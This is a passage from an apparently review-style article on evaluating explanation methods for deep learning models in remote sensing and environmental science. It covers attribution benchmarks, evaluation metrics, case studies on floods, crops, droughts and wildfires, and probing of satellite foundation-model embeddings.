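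This benchmark is easy because the cells do not interact. The team's next benchmark requires a network to recognise shapes. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a convolutional network to decide whether circular or square frames cover more of a 65-by-65-pixel image. Relative to a blank image, every pixel of a circle is evidence for the answer "circles", and every pixel of a square is evidence against it. The network classified just over 99% of the test images correctly, yet different explanation methods gave different explanations of the same prediction.

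A version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that combines two rules came closest to the truth in the example images, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. Integrated gradients reached only 0.5 to 0.6, partly because gradients can vary erratically from pixel to pixel, especially in deeper networks. The LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions reached just 0.1 to 0.2 because it gave circles and squares the same sign. A method's score on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

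Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to compensate. The predictions stayed exactly the same, as they would after a change of units from kelvin to degrees Celsius. But the frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input × gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most LRP rules assigned zero relevance to the body of the frames, because they always do so for an input of zero. Deep SHAP, which takes its reference values from the training data, produced much the same map as before.

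The team also explained a deeper network that counts atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air, in climate simulations. The maps from gradient-based methods were too noisy to interpret. Experts had outlined the rivers by hand, but these outlines could not serve as the true explanation because the network may also have used winds and moisture elsewhere. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial images of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class, though backgrounds in real landscapes are rarely so unrelated.

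### Five families of tests

For real images, researchers test properties that a good explanation should have. Klotz and colleagues examined ten metrics, two from each of five families: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity and randomization.

Faithfulness tests remove the parts that an attribution map marks as important and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Iterative removal of features, or IROF, divides the image into segments, ranks them by average attribution and removes them one after another. If $x_{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ top-ranked segments, the score is

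$$\mathrm{IROF}=1-\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\frac{f(x_{(k)})}{f(x)}.$$

Suppose the confidence falls to 80%, 40% and then 20% of its original value. Including the initial 100%, the average is 60%, so the score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A ranking that made the confidence fall faster, to 40%, 20% and 20%, would score 0.55. Klotz and colleagues print the formula without the "1 −", which would give a fast fall a low score. However, they describe high scores as better, and they report higher scores for real methods than for random maps, so they must have used the version above.

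A high IROF score shows that the marked segments matter to the network when they are removed in this particular way, but not that they matter most, because an untested ranking might produce a faster fall in confidence. A low score is also hard to interpret, because widespread classes tend to get low scores and small ones high scores, however good the explanations are. In one scene, confidence in "agricultural land" was still 0.98 after the most relevant 10% of pixels were removed and 0.64 after half were removed, because the remaining fields supplied the same evidence. The other faithfulness metric, the faithfulness estimate, correlates the total attribution of the removed pixels with the fall in confidence. This correlation becomes unstable if confidence hardly falls.

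Faithfulness metrics can be tested on problems with known answers. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) did this and found that metrics based on altering pixels failed to track the true features.

Robustness tests add a little noise $\delta$ to an image, too little to change the prediction, and measure how much the explanation $\Phi$ changes. The local Lipschitz estimate records the worst case:

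$$\mathrm{LLE}=\max_{\delta}\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi(x+\delta)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

Average sensitivity uses the average change instead. A low value means that sensor noise will not change the explanation map much, which is useful to know before comparing maps from two dates. But a method that returned the same map for every satellite image would get a perfect score. The noise used in the test must also be realistic for the sensor, because radar speckle multiplies the signal, whereas noise in multispectral images is mostly additive.

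Localization tests compare the explanation with a reference map of where the class is. Top-K intersection is the share of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the class:

$$\mathrm{TKI}=\frac{|\text{top }K\text{ pixels}\cap\text{class pixels}|}{K}.$$

If 80 of the top $K = 100$ pixels fall on buildings, the score is 0.8. This shows that the map highlights buildings, but not that the network relied on them. If forest fills the whole scene, every map scores 1, including a random one. Relevance rank accuracy, which sets $K$ to the number of class pixels, has the same weakness.

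Complexity tests measure how concentrated the attributions are. If $p_i$ is pixel $i$'s share of the total absolute attribution, the entropy is

$$\mathrm{CO}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy of an explanation map is 0 when one pixel has all the credit and about 9.6 when 14,400 pixels share it equally. A low value means only that the map is compact. Sparseness is a related metric for which higher values are better. For a scene covered in forest, occlusion marked all the trees evenly and scored 0.08 on sparseness. LRP marked one small area and scored 0.47, although Klotz and colleagues consider its map misleading.

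Randomization tests replace the network's trained parameters with random ones and compute the explanation again. Klotz and colleagues used a version that measures the relative rise in the disorder $\xi$ of the map:

$$\mathrm{MPRT}=\frac{\xi(\Phi_{\text{random}})-\xi(\Phi_{\text{trained}})}{\xi(\Phi_{\text{trained}})}.$$

If an explanation map stays the same when the network's parameters are randomized, it cannot reflect anything the network learned and may only be tracing edges in the image. If the map becomes disordered, it depends on the trained parameters, though it may still represent them badly. The random logit metric compares the explanations for two different classes and gives a good score if they differ.

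### How reliable are the tests?

Klotz and colleagues checked the metrics on three sets of labelled scenes: Sentinel-2 images of ten European countries, colour images with 0.5 m pixels of Thailand, Indonesia and India, and images with 4 m pixels of China. They used occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT to explain the predictions of convolutional networks.

To measure reliability, they added noise to the images or to the network's parameters. They called a disturbance minor if the predicted class stayed the same and disruptive if it changed. After a minor disturbance, a reliable metric should give similar scores and rank the five methods in the same order. After a disruptive one, the scores should change and the undisturbed explanation should rank higher. The reliability score is the average of these four results, each between 0 and 1.

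| Metric | Family | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Robustness | 0.68 |
| Parameter randomization (MPRT) | Randomization | 0.68 |
| Entropy (CO) | Complexity | 0.63 |
| IROF | Faithfulness | 0.60 |
| Random logit | Randomization | 0.60 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Faithfulness | 0.56 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | Localization | 0.52 |
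| Top-K intersection | Localization | 0.51 |

A metric that always returned the same number would score about 0.5, because it would be perfectly stable under minor disturbances but completely unresponsive to disruptive ones. The two localization metrics score only slightly higher because they return the same number whenever one class fills the scene.

Klotz and colleagues recommend robustness and randomization metrics because they are reliable, but acknowledge that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid. Neither kind of metric measures whether the network used the highlighted inputs. Faithfulness metrics come closest to measuring this, but they are among the less reliable metrics.

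Changing two settings made IROF more reliable on the Sentinel-2 images. Its reliability was 0.61 when it replaced segments with black and removed the most relevant ones first. Replacing segments with the mean value raised this to 0.64, and also removing the least relevant segments first raised it to 0.75. This order helps because it leaves a small class intact until late in the test, so the class's score depends less on how much of the scene it covers.

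### When random maps win

The comparison also included maps of random numbers, which explain nothing. Klotz and colleagues report all scores so that higher is better, and these maps scored best on the random logit metric on all three datasets, with an average of 0.97. They scored well because the metric gives a good score when the maps for two classes differ, and two sets of random numbers are unrelated.

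Random maps also had the best average sensitivity on two of the datasets. Klotz and colleagues explain that a large set of evenly distributed random numbers stays relatively stable, on average, when noise is added. The local Lipschitz estimate uses the largest change instead, so random maps do worse on it. Even so, random maps scored better than LIME on this metric, the most reliable one, on all three datasets, averaging 0.61 against LIME's 0.34. LIME chooses at random which segments to hide, which may explain part of its instability.

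Random maps also help in judging other scores. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT tied for the best average IROF score, 0.61, but random maps scored 0.47. Random maps score well above zero because removing enough of any image eventually lowers the model's confidence.

Grad-CAM had the best average over all the metrics, but this depends on giving compactness and overlap with labels the same weight as faithfulness. Occlusion did best on the faithfulness estimate, averaging 0.73. In an older comparison of ten methods on two satellite datasets, *Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks*, Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos (2021) judged occlusion, Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable, but noted that none of them produces detailed maps. LIME scored below random numbers on one metric in the newer comparison, which shows how much such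 rankings depend on what is measured.

### Sixteen metrics on buildings

Using more metrics does not necessarily show which explanation is best. *Towards Global Interpretability* (Yilmaz and Kavzoglu, 2026) used 16 metrics to compare three ways of explaining a network that outlines buildings in aerial images of Boston: plain gradients, GradientSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and Guided Grad-CAM (which adds fine detail to Grad-CAM with a second gradient method). The main results come from 547 image patches in which buildings covered more than 20% of the area.

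| Metric (higher is better) | Plain gradients | GradientSHAP | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attribution on buildings | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Sparseness | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Faithfulness estimate | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Guided Grad-CAM scored best on most metrics, and Yilmaz and Kavzoglu conclude that it gives the more consistent and reliable explanations. However, its lead was clearest on metrics that reward compact maps matching the building outlines. GradientSHAP did much better on the faithfulness estimate, but all three methods scored about zero on faithfulness correlation, a metric with almost the same purpose. The three methods had the same average sensitivity to four decimal places, so that metric gave no basis for choosing between them.

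None of the 16 metrics is a randomization test. This gap matters because buildings have sharp edges, so a method that mainly traces edges would score well on both localization and sparseness regardless of what the network had learned.

The study also shows that judging from one example can mislead. On a single patch, plain gradients had a faithfulness estimate of −0.95, which suggests that the importance they assigned to the pixels was almost exactly backwards. Over the 547 patches, the estimate was −0.08, which indicates almost no relationship.

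Another way to test an explanation of a building segmentation is to remove the pixels it highlights and measure how many building pixels the network still finds. Hammoud, Gizzini and Ghandour compared Grad-CAM with five related methods in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI in Semantic Segmentation*. The network originally found 93.6% of the building pixels. It still found 85.7% after the pixels highlighted by Grad-CAM were removed, but only 49.1% after those highlighted by Score-CAM were removed. Score-CAM also did best when only the highlighted pixels were kept, with the network finding 74.8% of the building pixels.

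These figures favour Score-CAM, but they have two weaknesses. First, the methods shared a brightness threshold for deciding which pixels to remove, so a method that highlights a larger area removes more of the image and has an advantage. Second, when only the highlighted pixels were kept, the network marked 45.8% of the non-building pixels as buildings with Score-CAM and 72.9% with Grad-CAM, compared with 1.4% on the original image. Such a large rise suggests that the network was responding to the blanked-out areas, which are unlike anything in a normal aerial photograph.

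### Do methods and retrained networks agree?

If no single test is decisive, agreement between methods might be good evidence. However, common methods such as Grad-CAM and occlusion often give different explanations, as Stomberg (2026) reports in *Improving Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications to Land Cover Mapping*. Stomberg developed a harmonization procedure that substantially reduces the differences and used it on Sentinel-2 images to map how natural the landscapes of Fennoscandia are.

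Harmonized maps are easier to use because the result depends less on the analyst's choice of method. But once a procedure has made the methods agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that they are right. Methods that agree without such a procedure can also mislead if they share a flaw. In the shifted images of circles and squares, several methods marked the body of the frames as unimportant, and all were wrong for the same reason.

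Retraining tests whether an explanation is specific to one network or applies to the problem more generally. If retrained networks use different inputs, as those of Krell and colleagues mostly did, their explanations should differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures this difference by comparing the most important inputs of pairs of models with similar accuracy. If two networks share only three of their top ten inputs, they probably base their predictions on different evidence.

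Coarser explanations, like the blocks of cells that Krell and colleagues tried, may change less with retraining than pixel maps do. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and compares how strongly different models rely on each. The correlations between the models' region rankings stayed largely stable across training runs for two types of network. If the same region stands out after retraining, a forester could therefore be more confident that the network relies on the valley floor than that it relies on the exact pixels marked there.

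Another way to test an explanation is to give a second network only the parts of each image that the explanation highlights. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) reports that the second network's accuracy fell only slightly, even when its design differed from the first's, as long as both had learned from the same data. The highlighted parts therefore contained enough information to identify the class, but the second network might use different parts if it received the whole image. For example, two networks could rely on different fields in a farmland scene, and each could still recognise farmland from the fields the other used.

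## What have explanations revealed about environmental models?

Researchers have used explanations to look for faults in environmental models, to check models against physics or plant growth, and to suggest scientific hypotheses. In the studies described here, the explanations mostly confirmed what the researchers expected. In one case they led to a more accurate crop classifier. Other explanations raised suspicions or hypotheses that the researchers did not test.

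### A possible shortcut in flood maps

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to people's facial expressions, and could not answer when it did not see a face. A satellite model could similarly identify a crop from the haze of the region where it usually grows. Accuracy tests can miss a shortcut if the test images contain the same pattern. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), explanations exposed a shortcut that had hardly any effect on accuracy.

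Flood mapping is a good place to look for shortcuts because physics predicts which inputs should matter. Under cloud, a network should rely mainly on radar. Where the cloud is thin, near-infrared light can also help because it gets through better than visible light. Earlier flood studies used explanations to validate or compare models, and *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes several of them. *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* (Lee and Li, 2026) went further and measured how well explanations agreed with the physics.

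The study used 900 pairs of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images from 18 floods and trained five types of network, ten times each, to map water. It then computed Shapley values for three groups of inputs: radar, visible bands and near-infrared. The alignment score is the share of correctly identified water pixels under cloud for which radar had the largest Shapley value. The table compares this score with the maps' accuracy, measured as the area marked as water in both the map and the reference, divided by the area marked as water in either.

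| Network | Accuracy under cloud | Alignment score | Standard deviation of alignment over 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 84% | 55% | 24 points |
| U-Net++ | 84% | 78% | 15 points |
| U-Net | 84% | 78% | 13 points |
| PyramidMamba | 86% | 84% | 11 points |
| SMAGNet | 85% | 91% | 10 points |

The maps were almost equally accurate, but the explanations differed widely, even between runs of the same network. In one run, the visible bands were rated most important for about a tenth of the water pixels, mainly where the cloud was too thick for visible light from the ground to reach the satellite. Lee and Li suspect that the network had learned that thick cloud and floods tend to occur together.

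This is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to add thick cloud to images of dry land and see whether the network marks more water. The explanation method may also be partly responsible. To "remove" the visible bands, it replaces them with average values but leaves the near-infrared band as bright as the cloud, a combination that was probably absent from the training data. The score also covers only correctly marked pixels, so it cannot show whether the suspected shortcut causes errors.

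Where the near-infrared signal was low, which suggests thin cloud, Lee and Li counted both radar and near-infrared as correct explanations. All five networks then scored above 95%. This test is easier because two of the three groups count as correct, and a random ranking would score 58%.

Lee and Li's second experiment shows that a network can use the expected inputs and still produce a poor map. They trained three of the network types on radar images from before and after floods. The training labels for flooded open land came from rules based on radar brightness, so the networks were expected to rely on brightness. They did, with alignment to the expected explanation above 99% in all three test regions. But around Nova Kakhovka in Ukraine, their accuracy for open land was only 41 to 43%. The high alignment shows that the networks had learned the labelling rules, which evidently did not work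 well there.

Alignment could still help someone choose between equally accurate networks. For floods under cloud cover, it seems sensible to prefer a network that relies on radar, although Lee and Li do not show that such a network does better on new floods.

### Removing whole data sources from a naturalness model

An explanation can also cover a whole data source, which may help a team decide what data to collect. In *Deep Occlusion Framework for Multimodal Earth Observation Data*, Ekim and Schmitt (2024) explained a network that rates the naturalness of land from 0 to 100. Their dataset has 8,144 scenes from protected areas around the world. The network receives ten Sentinel-2 bands, two Sentinel-1 bands, a land-cover map and a nighttime lights image.

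Ekim and Schmitt set one source at a time to zero and measured how far the network's embedding of the scene moved. For source $m$, the influence score is

$$D_m=\lVert h(x)-h(x_{-m})\rVert,$$

where $h(x)$ is the embedding of the complete input and $h(x_{-m})$ is the embedding without that source. Sentinel-2 had the most influence on average, followed by Sentinel-1. Night lights had the most influence in one residential scene.

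To check the scores, they trained networks on one source at a time, and on all sources except one. Leaving out Sentinel-2 gave the worst predictions, which agrees with its high influence score. However, the network trained on Sentinel-1 alone gave the best predictions. These results are compatible because the influence score describes what a trained network uses, whereas training on one source tests whether that source is sufficient. A team using the influence scores to choose a single source would pick Sentinel-2, but Sentinel-1 worked better alone.

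The scores are also hard to compare across sources. Removing Sentinel-2 changes ten of the network's 14 input channels, while removing the night lights changes one. Zero represents no reflected light for Sentinel-2 but an average value for the other sources, which Ekim and Schmitt standardised. They report a consistent pattern with ones or random noise in place of zeros, so the choice of zero probably does not fully explain the result. Another problem is that an embedding can move a long way without changing the prediction much, if the later layers are insensitive to that kind of change.

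The influence of night lights reveals little about nature itself. The naturalness index that the network learns to predict combines population density, land transformation, accessibility and electrical power. Night lights are closely related to electrical power, so the network can use them to estimate part of the index. If a village turned off its street lamps, the network might rate it as more natural even though its land had not changed.

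### Do crop models follow plant growth?

Najjar compared explanations of crop yield models with what agronomists know about growth. The models covered soybeans in Argentina and Uruguay, and rapeseed and wheat in Germany. Adding up the attributions for each growth stage showed that flowering was important for rapeseed, which fits research that describes it as the critical stage for yield. Flowering also changes how a rapeseed field reflects light, so satellites can detect it. For wheat, the important stages included tillering, when the plants grow side shoots that may later bear grain.

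Najjar concludes that the models learned agronomically meaningful patterns. This may be right, but the check was not very demanding, because Najjar looked for agronomic reasons after seeing the results. One can find such reasons for almost any stage. For soybeans, Najjar cites canopy growth early in the season, pod and seed development in the middle, and the visible colour of ripe pods at the end. In a stricter test, agronomists would rank the stages before seeing any attributions. Najjar's comparison confirmed expectations and didn't change the models.

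Another model in the thesis shows how much explanations depend on the method used. It processes satellite images, weather, soil and terrain in separate parts of the network, and its last layer adds up their contributions. Najjar explained its predictions for 50 corn fields with two methods. One calculated each source's share of that sum, and the other used Shapley values with the dataset average as the baseline.

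| Data source | Share of the last layer's sum | Share of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 29.4% | 89.5% |
| Soil | 41.3% | under 2% |
| Terrain | 15.1% | under 1% |
| Weather | 14.2% | 7.9% |

Najjar attributes the difference to the first method using only the last layer, while Shapley values use the whole network. A constant contribution could produce the same pattern. If soil adds 4 tonnes to the estimate for every field, and the total is usually about 10 tonnes, soil has a 40% share of the sum. But replacing a field's soil data with the average changes nothing, so soil's Shapley value is zero. Someone deciding whether to pay for soil maps would need to know what the percentage measures. The most direct evidence of their value would be the accuracy of a model trained without soil data.

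### Explanations that led to a different model

Najjar also used explanations to choose inputs for a network that identifies six crops in Ghana and South Sudan. With ten Sentinel-2 bands, the network classified 67% of validation pixels correctly. The first red-edge band, which lies between visible red and near-infrared, and the first shortwave-infrared band had the largest Shapley values, each about 20% of the total.

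Najjar then replaced the bands with vegetation indices that used the important ones. The seven indices were the normalised difference vegetation index itself and six variants, each with one of its two bands swapped for another. The best single index reached 65%. The best pair reached 70%, three percentage points more than all ten bands:

$$\frac{\text{NIR}-\text{RE}_1}{\text{NIR}+\text{RE}_1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\text{NIR}-\text{SWIR}_2}{\text{NIR}+\text{SWIR}_2}.$$

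Here NIR is near-infrared, $\text{RE}_1$ is the first red-edge band and $\text{SWIR}_2$ is the second shortwave-infrared band.

In this case an explanation led to a better model, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The pair scored best of the 14 index models that Najjar compared on the same validation data, so part of the gain could be luck. A comparison with randomly chosen pairs would show how much the explanations helped. Some results also contradicted the attributions. The network relied heavily on the first red-edge band to recognise soybeans, but the index built from that band identified only 34% of them, the lowest score of any single index. The index built from the third band identified 49%.

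Explanations can also show which inputs a model can do without. Najjar repeatedly removed the least important band and retrained the network. On a Swiss crop yield dataset, the network still matched its original performance after losing more than 80% of its bands. The last band left was a shortwave-infrared band when Shapley values were used to rank the bands and a red-edge band when a gradient method was used, and either one alone still gave high performance. The procedure therefore found sets of inputs that were sufficient, but the task did not require any particular set.

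Najjar trained networks for land-use mapping, tree identification and yield prediction to predict some of the extra inputs from satellite images, alongside the main output, so users no longer have to supply them. Accuracy stayed close to that of networks trained only for the main task. Errors in the different outputs were strongly correlated, and Najjar proposes using this to explain the main prediction. For example, if a network got both the terrain and the land use wrong at one place, the terrain error might help explain the land-use error. But a cloudy image could cause both errors, so the correlation alone does not show that one caused the other.

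### Hypotheses about drought and forests

Comparing explanations from normal and extreme conditions can suggest how an event developed. Pellicer-Valero, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Earth Surface Forecasting under Extreme Events*, trained a network to forecast vegetation greenness five days ahead. They used Sentinel-2 images, weather, land cover and elevation for about 40,000 small areas around the world. The network accounted for 91% of the variation in greenness at places and dates kept for testing, compared with 83% for repeating the last clear observation.

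The team then studied the heatwave and drought that struck central South America in October 2020. They applied integrated gradients to 24 affected areas and compared the results with those from the same weeks a year earlier. In the normal year, the usual temperature and air pressure for the season were the most important weather inputs. During the event, unusual values of evaporation and latent heat flux (the energy that evaporating water carries away from the surface) were the most important.

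In one area in Paraguay, the attributions for the satellite bands changed sign about two to three weeks before the event. Pellicer-Valero and colleagues suggest that such changes might show how long a drought had been developing. This hypothesis is new, but the evidence for it is one example that the team chose for close study. Researchers could test it by looking for the same change before other droughts, checking how often it occurs without one, and comparing its timing with soil moisture measurements.

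Other parts of the explanation were harder to understand. Pixels hidden by cloud had strong attributions, even though they show no vegetation. The team suggests that cloud itself may help to predict greenness, which is possible because clouds bring rain. The strong attributions could also be a side effect of the method, because integrated gradients scales each attribution by the input's distance from the baseline, and clouds are very bright. The team acknowledges that it could not always connect the explanations satisfactorily to existing knowledge.

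The choice of baseline also affects explanations of forest models. *Exploring Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Forest Classification* (2026) used Sentinel-2 time series to separate pure stands of Norway spruce from mixed ones. With a baseline of zero, a red-edge band had the highest attribution for both classes. When each class served as the baseline for the other, a shortwave-infrared band had the highest attribution. The second comparison is more useful to a forester because it concerns the difference between the two kinds of stand. The attributions also did not peak when the typical seasonal curves of the classes were furthest apart. The network may have used combinations of bands and dates that are hard to see in such curves, which ecologists could investigate.

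### What a model uses and what causes the outcome

Najjar's work on soybeans has a clear example of a model relying on something other than the main determinant of yield. Across 50 fields, the most influential weather inputs usually came from early growth and shortly before harvest. Agronomic research, however, has found that stress between late pod formation and full seed reduces yield more than stress at any other time, while stress at maturity has almost no effect. A farmer who treated the attributions as advice might water the crop at the wrong time.

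The network could still predict yield well. If a drought damages the plants while their pods are forming, the damage may appear in the satellite images, so the weather data for those weeks add little. Weather near harvest might help indirectly, for example by identifying the region or the sowing date. Najjar suggests instead that severe drought at maturity can cause losses, and that the model may have missed important patterns during pod formation. The attributions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

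An input can even be a consequence of what the network predicts and still be useful for the prediction. In the South American drought, low evaporation could indicate dry soil that will soon harm the plants. But damaged plants also release less water, so low evaporation may partly reflect harm that has already happened.

Accurate models of the same phenomenon can have different explanations, which suggests that attributions may not identify causes. *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* (2026) compared four networks that predict the spread of simulated fires. For two of them, the distance to the fire front was the most important input, with occlusion scores of about 0.33 and 0.32. A third, ResNet-50, barely used the distance (0.004) and relied on the map of the current fire instead. The fourth, a transformer-based network, gave more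 weight to fuel and terrain.

These differences reveal more about the networks than about fire, because the distance to the front contains much the same information as the fire map, in a form that some networks can use more easily. ResNet-50 was the weakest of the convolutional networks, perhaps because it never learned to use the distance, so the explanation suggests a way to improve it. Rankings include only the inputs tested, so an earlier version of the analysis, which left out the fire map, missed ResNet-50's most important input.

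Studies of fire risk sometimes treat attributions as causes. *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada* (2026) computes SHAP values separately for each type of land cover and presents them as showing regional differences in "the underlying wildfire mechanisms". The values show that the model uses different inputs in different kinds of vegetation, but not that changing one of those inputs would change the number of fires. *From Black Box to Insight* (2025) found that temperature was important in every type of model it tested, which makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one network. But hot days are often dry too, so this agreement cannot separate the effect of heat from that of drought.

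### Do explanations help the people who use them?

The most direct test of whether an explanation is useful is to give it to some people and not to others, then compare how well the two groups do. Such experiments seem to be rare in remote sensing, so there is little direct evidence on whether attribution maps help the people who use satellite maps.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an online experiment using ordinary photographs and separate groups of participants. Attribution maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation helped people learn about some of the image features that the network was sensitive to. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues argue that researchers should look beyond explanations of single images.

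Whether this benefit carries over to satellite maps is uncertain. People already know what a cat or a car looks like, but few can judge whether a shortwave-infrared band should affect a model's prediction in March. An explanation that looks scientific could also make users trust a wrong map more. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of flood analysts the same maps, showing the attributions to only one group, and asking both to mark the areas they think are wrong. Some errors should have plausible explanations, to check whether the attributions help analysts find mistakes or lead them to overlook some.

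## What do the embeddings of satellite foundation models contain?

Attribution maps link a prediction to pixels, bands and dates, but many mapmakers no longer work with images. They use a foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on mostly unlabelled data so that others can reuse it for many tasks. Some developers run these models over the whole world and publish the embeddings, which users download instead of the satellite images.

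Google's widely used AlphaEarth Foundations model compresses a year of satellite images into an embedding of 64 numbers for every 10 m pixel of land (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEarth Foundations*). During training, other networks had to use the embeddings to reconstruct the images, GEDI lidar data, climate data, elevation and a US land-cover map. Training also matched the embeddings with text about the same places. The network never received coordinates. Google produced the published embeddings from Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat images alone, as Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) explain in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

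Suppose a forester trains a small model to predict tree height from these embeddings. Integrated gradients might show that dimension 12 added 3 m to one estimate, but dimension 12 doesn't correspond to a wavelength or date, and it has no unit. Tracing the dimension back to the images would require the original network, which Google has not released. Even with the network, an attribution map would show only which pixels and dates changed dimension 12, not what the dimension stands for. Researchers therefore study what information the embeddings contain.

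### Probing an embedding

A probe is a simple model that predicts a known quantity from an embedding. To look for temperature, a researcher collects the embeddings of thousands of places with known temperatures, sets some of the places aside and fits the probe to the rest. The network that produced the embeddings stays unchanged. A linear probe predicts the temperature from an embedding $e$ of $D$ numbers as

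$$\hat y=b+\sum_{j=1}^{D}w_je_j,$$

where training chooses the constant $b$ and the weights $w_j$. The researcher then tests the probe on the places set aside:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the true values $y_i$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. If temperatures across a country have a standard deviation of 8 °C, an $R^2$ of 0.97 means a typical error of about 1.4 °C.

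Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, assembled 12.1 million samples covering 26 environmental variables across the continental United States from 2017 to 2023. Random forests, which are more flexible than linear probes, predicted 12 of the variables from the embeddings with an $R^2$ above 0.90. Their $R^2$ was 0.97 for mean air temperature, 0.96 for elevation and 0.93 for tree cover, but only 0.56 for population density and 0.30 for the direction a slope faces.

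Some of the high scores are unsurprising, because AlphaEarth's training required the embeddings to contain much the same information. For example, Rahman took soil moisture, runoff and evapotranspiration from ERA5-Land, a climate dataset that AlphaEarth learned to reconstruct.

Rahman also tested whether the results hold in other places and years. Leaving out 2° × 2° blocks of land lowered the $R^2$ of a transformer trained on the same task by only 0.017 on average, but by 0.083 for runoff. To compare years, Rahman correlated each embedding dimension with all 26 variables separately for each year. The sets of correlations from different years were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.963. This is partly to be expected, because the wet and dry parts of the country are mostly the same every year, and it does not mean that the embeddings themselves stayed the same.

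### Do single dimensions have a meaning?

Individual dimensions are harder to interpret. In Rahman's analysis, dimension A57 correlated most strongly with annual rainfall (0.78), but nearly as strongly with leaf area (0.76), dew point (0.74) and elevation (−0.70). These quantities vary together across the United States, so calling A57 the rainfall dimension would be misleading.

Different ways of ranking the dimensions also agreed only moderately. Rahman compared simple correlations with the random forests' importance scores, which measure how much accuracy falls when one dimension's values are shuffled. Across all 1,664 dimension-variable pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.45. The top variable was the same under both measures for 11 of the 64 dimensions. When Rahman added the transformer's gradients as a third method, no dimension had the same top variable under all three. These results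 do not support Rahman's claim in the abstract that the strongest relationships converge across the three methods.

A few embedding dimensions are often enough to distinguish a land-cover class. In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Arias and colleagues (2026) ran more than 130,000 experiments in regions around the world, each training a classifier to separate one class from all the others. They ranked the dimensions by importance, then retrained the classifier with the top one, the top two and so on to find how many it needed to reach 98% of its full performance. Water needed two dimensions, built-up land five and shrubland 12. Of the 64 dimensions, 20 were in the minimum set needed for just one class, 23 were in the sets for several classes and 21 were in none.

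Like the bands in Najjar's crop yield models, these sets are sufficient, but other sets might work as well. The 21 remaining dimensions still contain information. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number the dimensions from 1, while Rahman numbers them from 0. If their numbering is otherwise the same, Rahman's A57, which is related to rainfall, is one of the 21. This would make sense, because rainfall varies much less within one region than across the United States, so it does little to separate a field from a nearby forest.

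### How accessible the information is

Comparing a linear probe with a more flexible one shows whether a weighted sum is enough to extract the information. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (Mocharla and Patel, 2026) probed 11 models for temperature, precipitation, sunlight, air pressure and soil moisture on the day of each image. The values came from ERA5, a global dataset that combines weather observations with a physical model. The table gives the average $R^2$ over the five variables for some of the models. DINO, MoCo and MAE are three ways of training on unlabelled images, which the paper compared using the same type of network and the same data.

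| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| TerraMind | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| DINO | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Prithvi V2 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| MoCo | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| MAE | −0.43 | −0.18 |

Prithvi's embeddings contain much more climate information than a linear probe can extract. The linear probes' negative scores mean that they did worse than predicting the average. Mocharla and Patel report that DINO, MoCo and MAE perform similarly on standard mapping tasks, so these tasks may not reveal large differences in what embeddings contain.

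A flexible probe might also memorise its training examples. To check this, Mocharla and Patel shuffled the climate values among the images and retrained the probes. The probes for DINO did far better with the real values than with the shuffled ones, which indicates that they were extracting information from the embeddings. The difference was small for MoCo and MAE.

### What location alone reveals

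Shuffling does not test whether a probe merely predicts climate from location, because it also breaks the link between the two. If an embedding identifies a pixel as northern Minnesota, that is enough to estimate its mean temperature well and its elevation fairly well. AlphaEarth received no coordinates, but vegetation and field patterns could still reveal the region.

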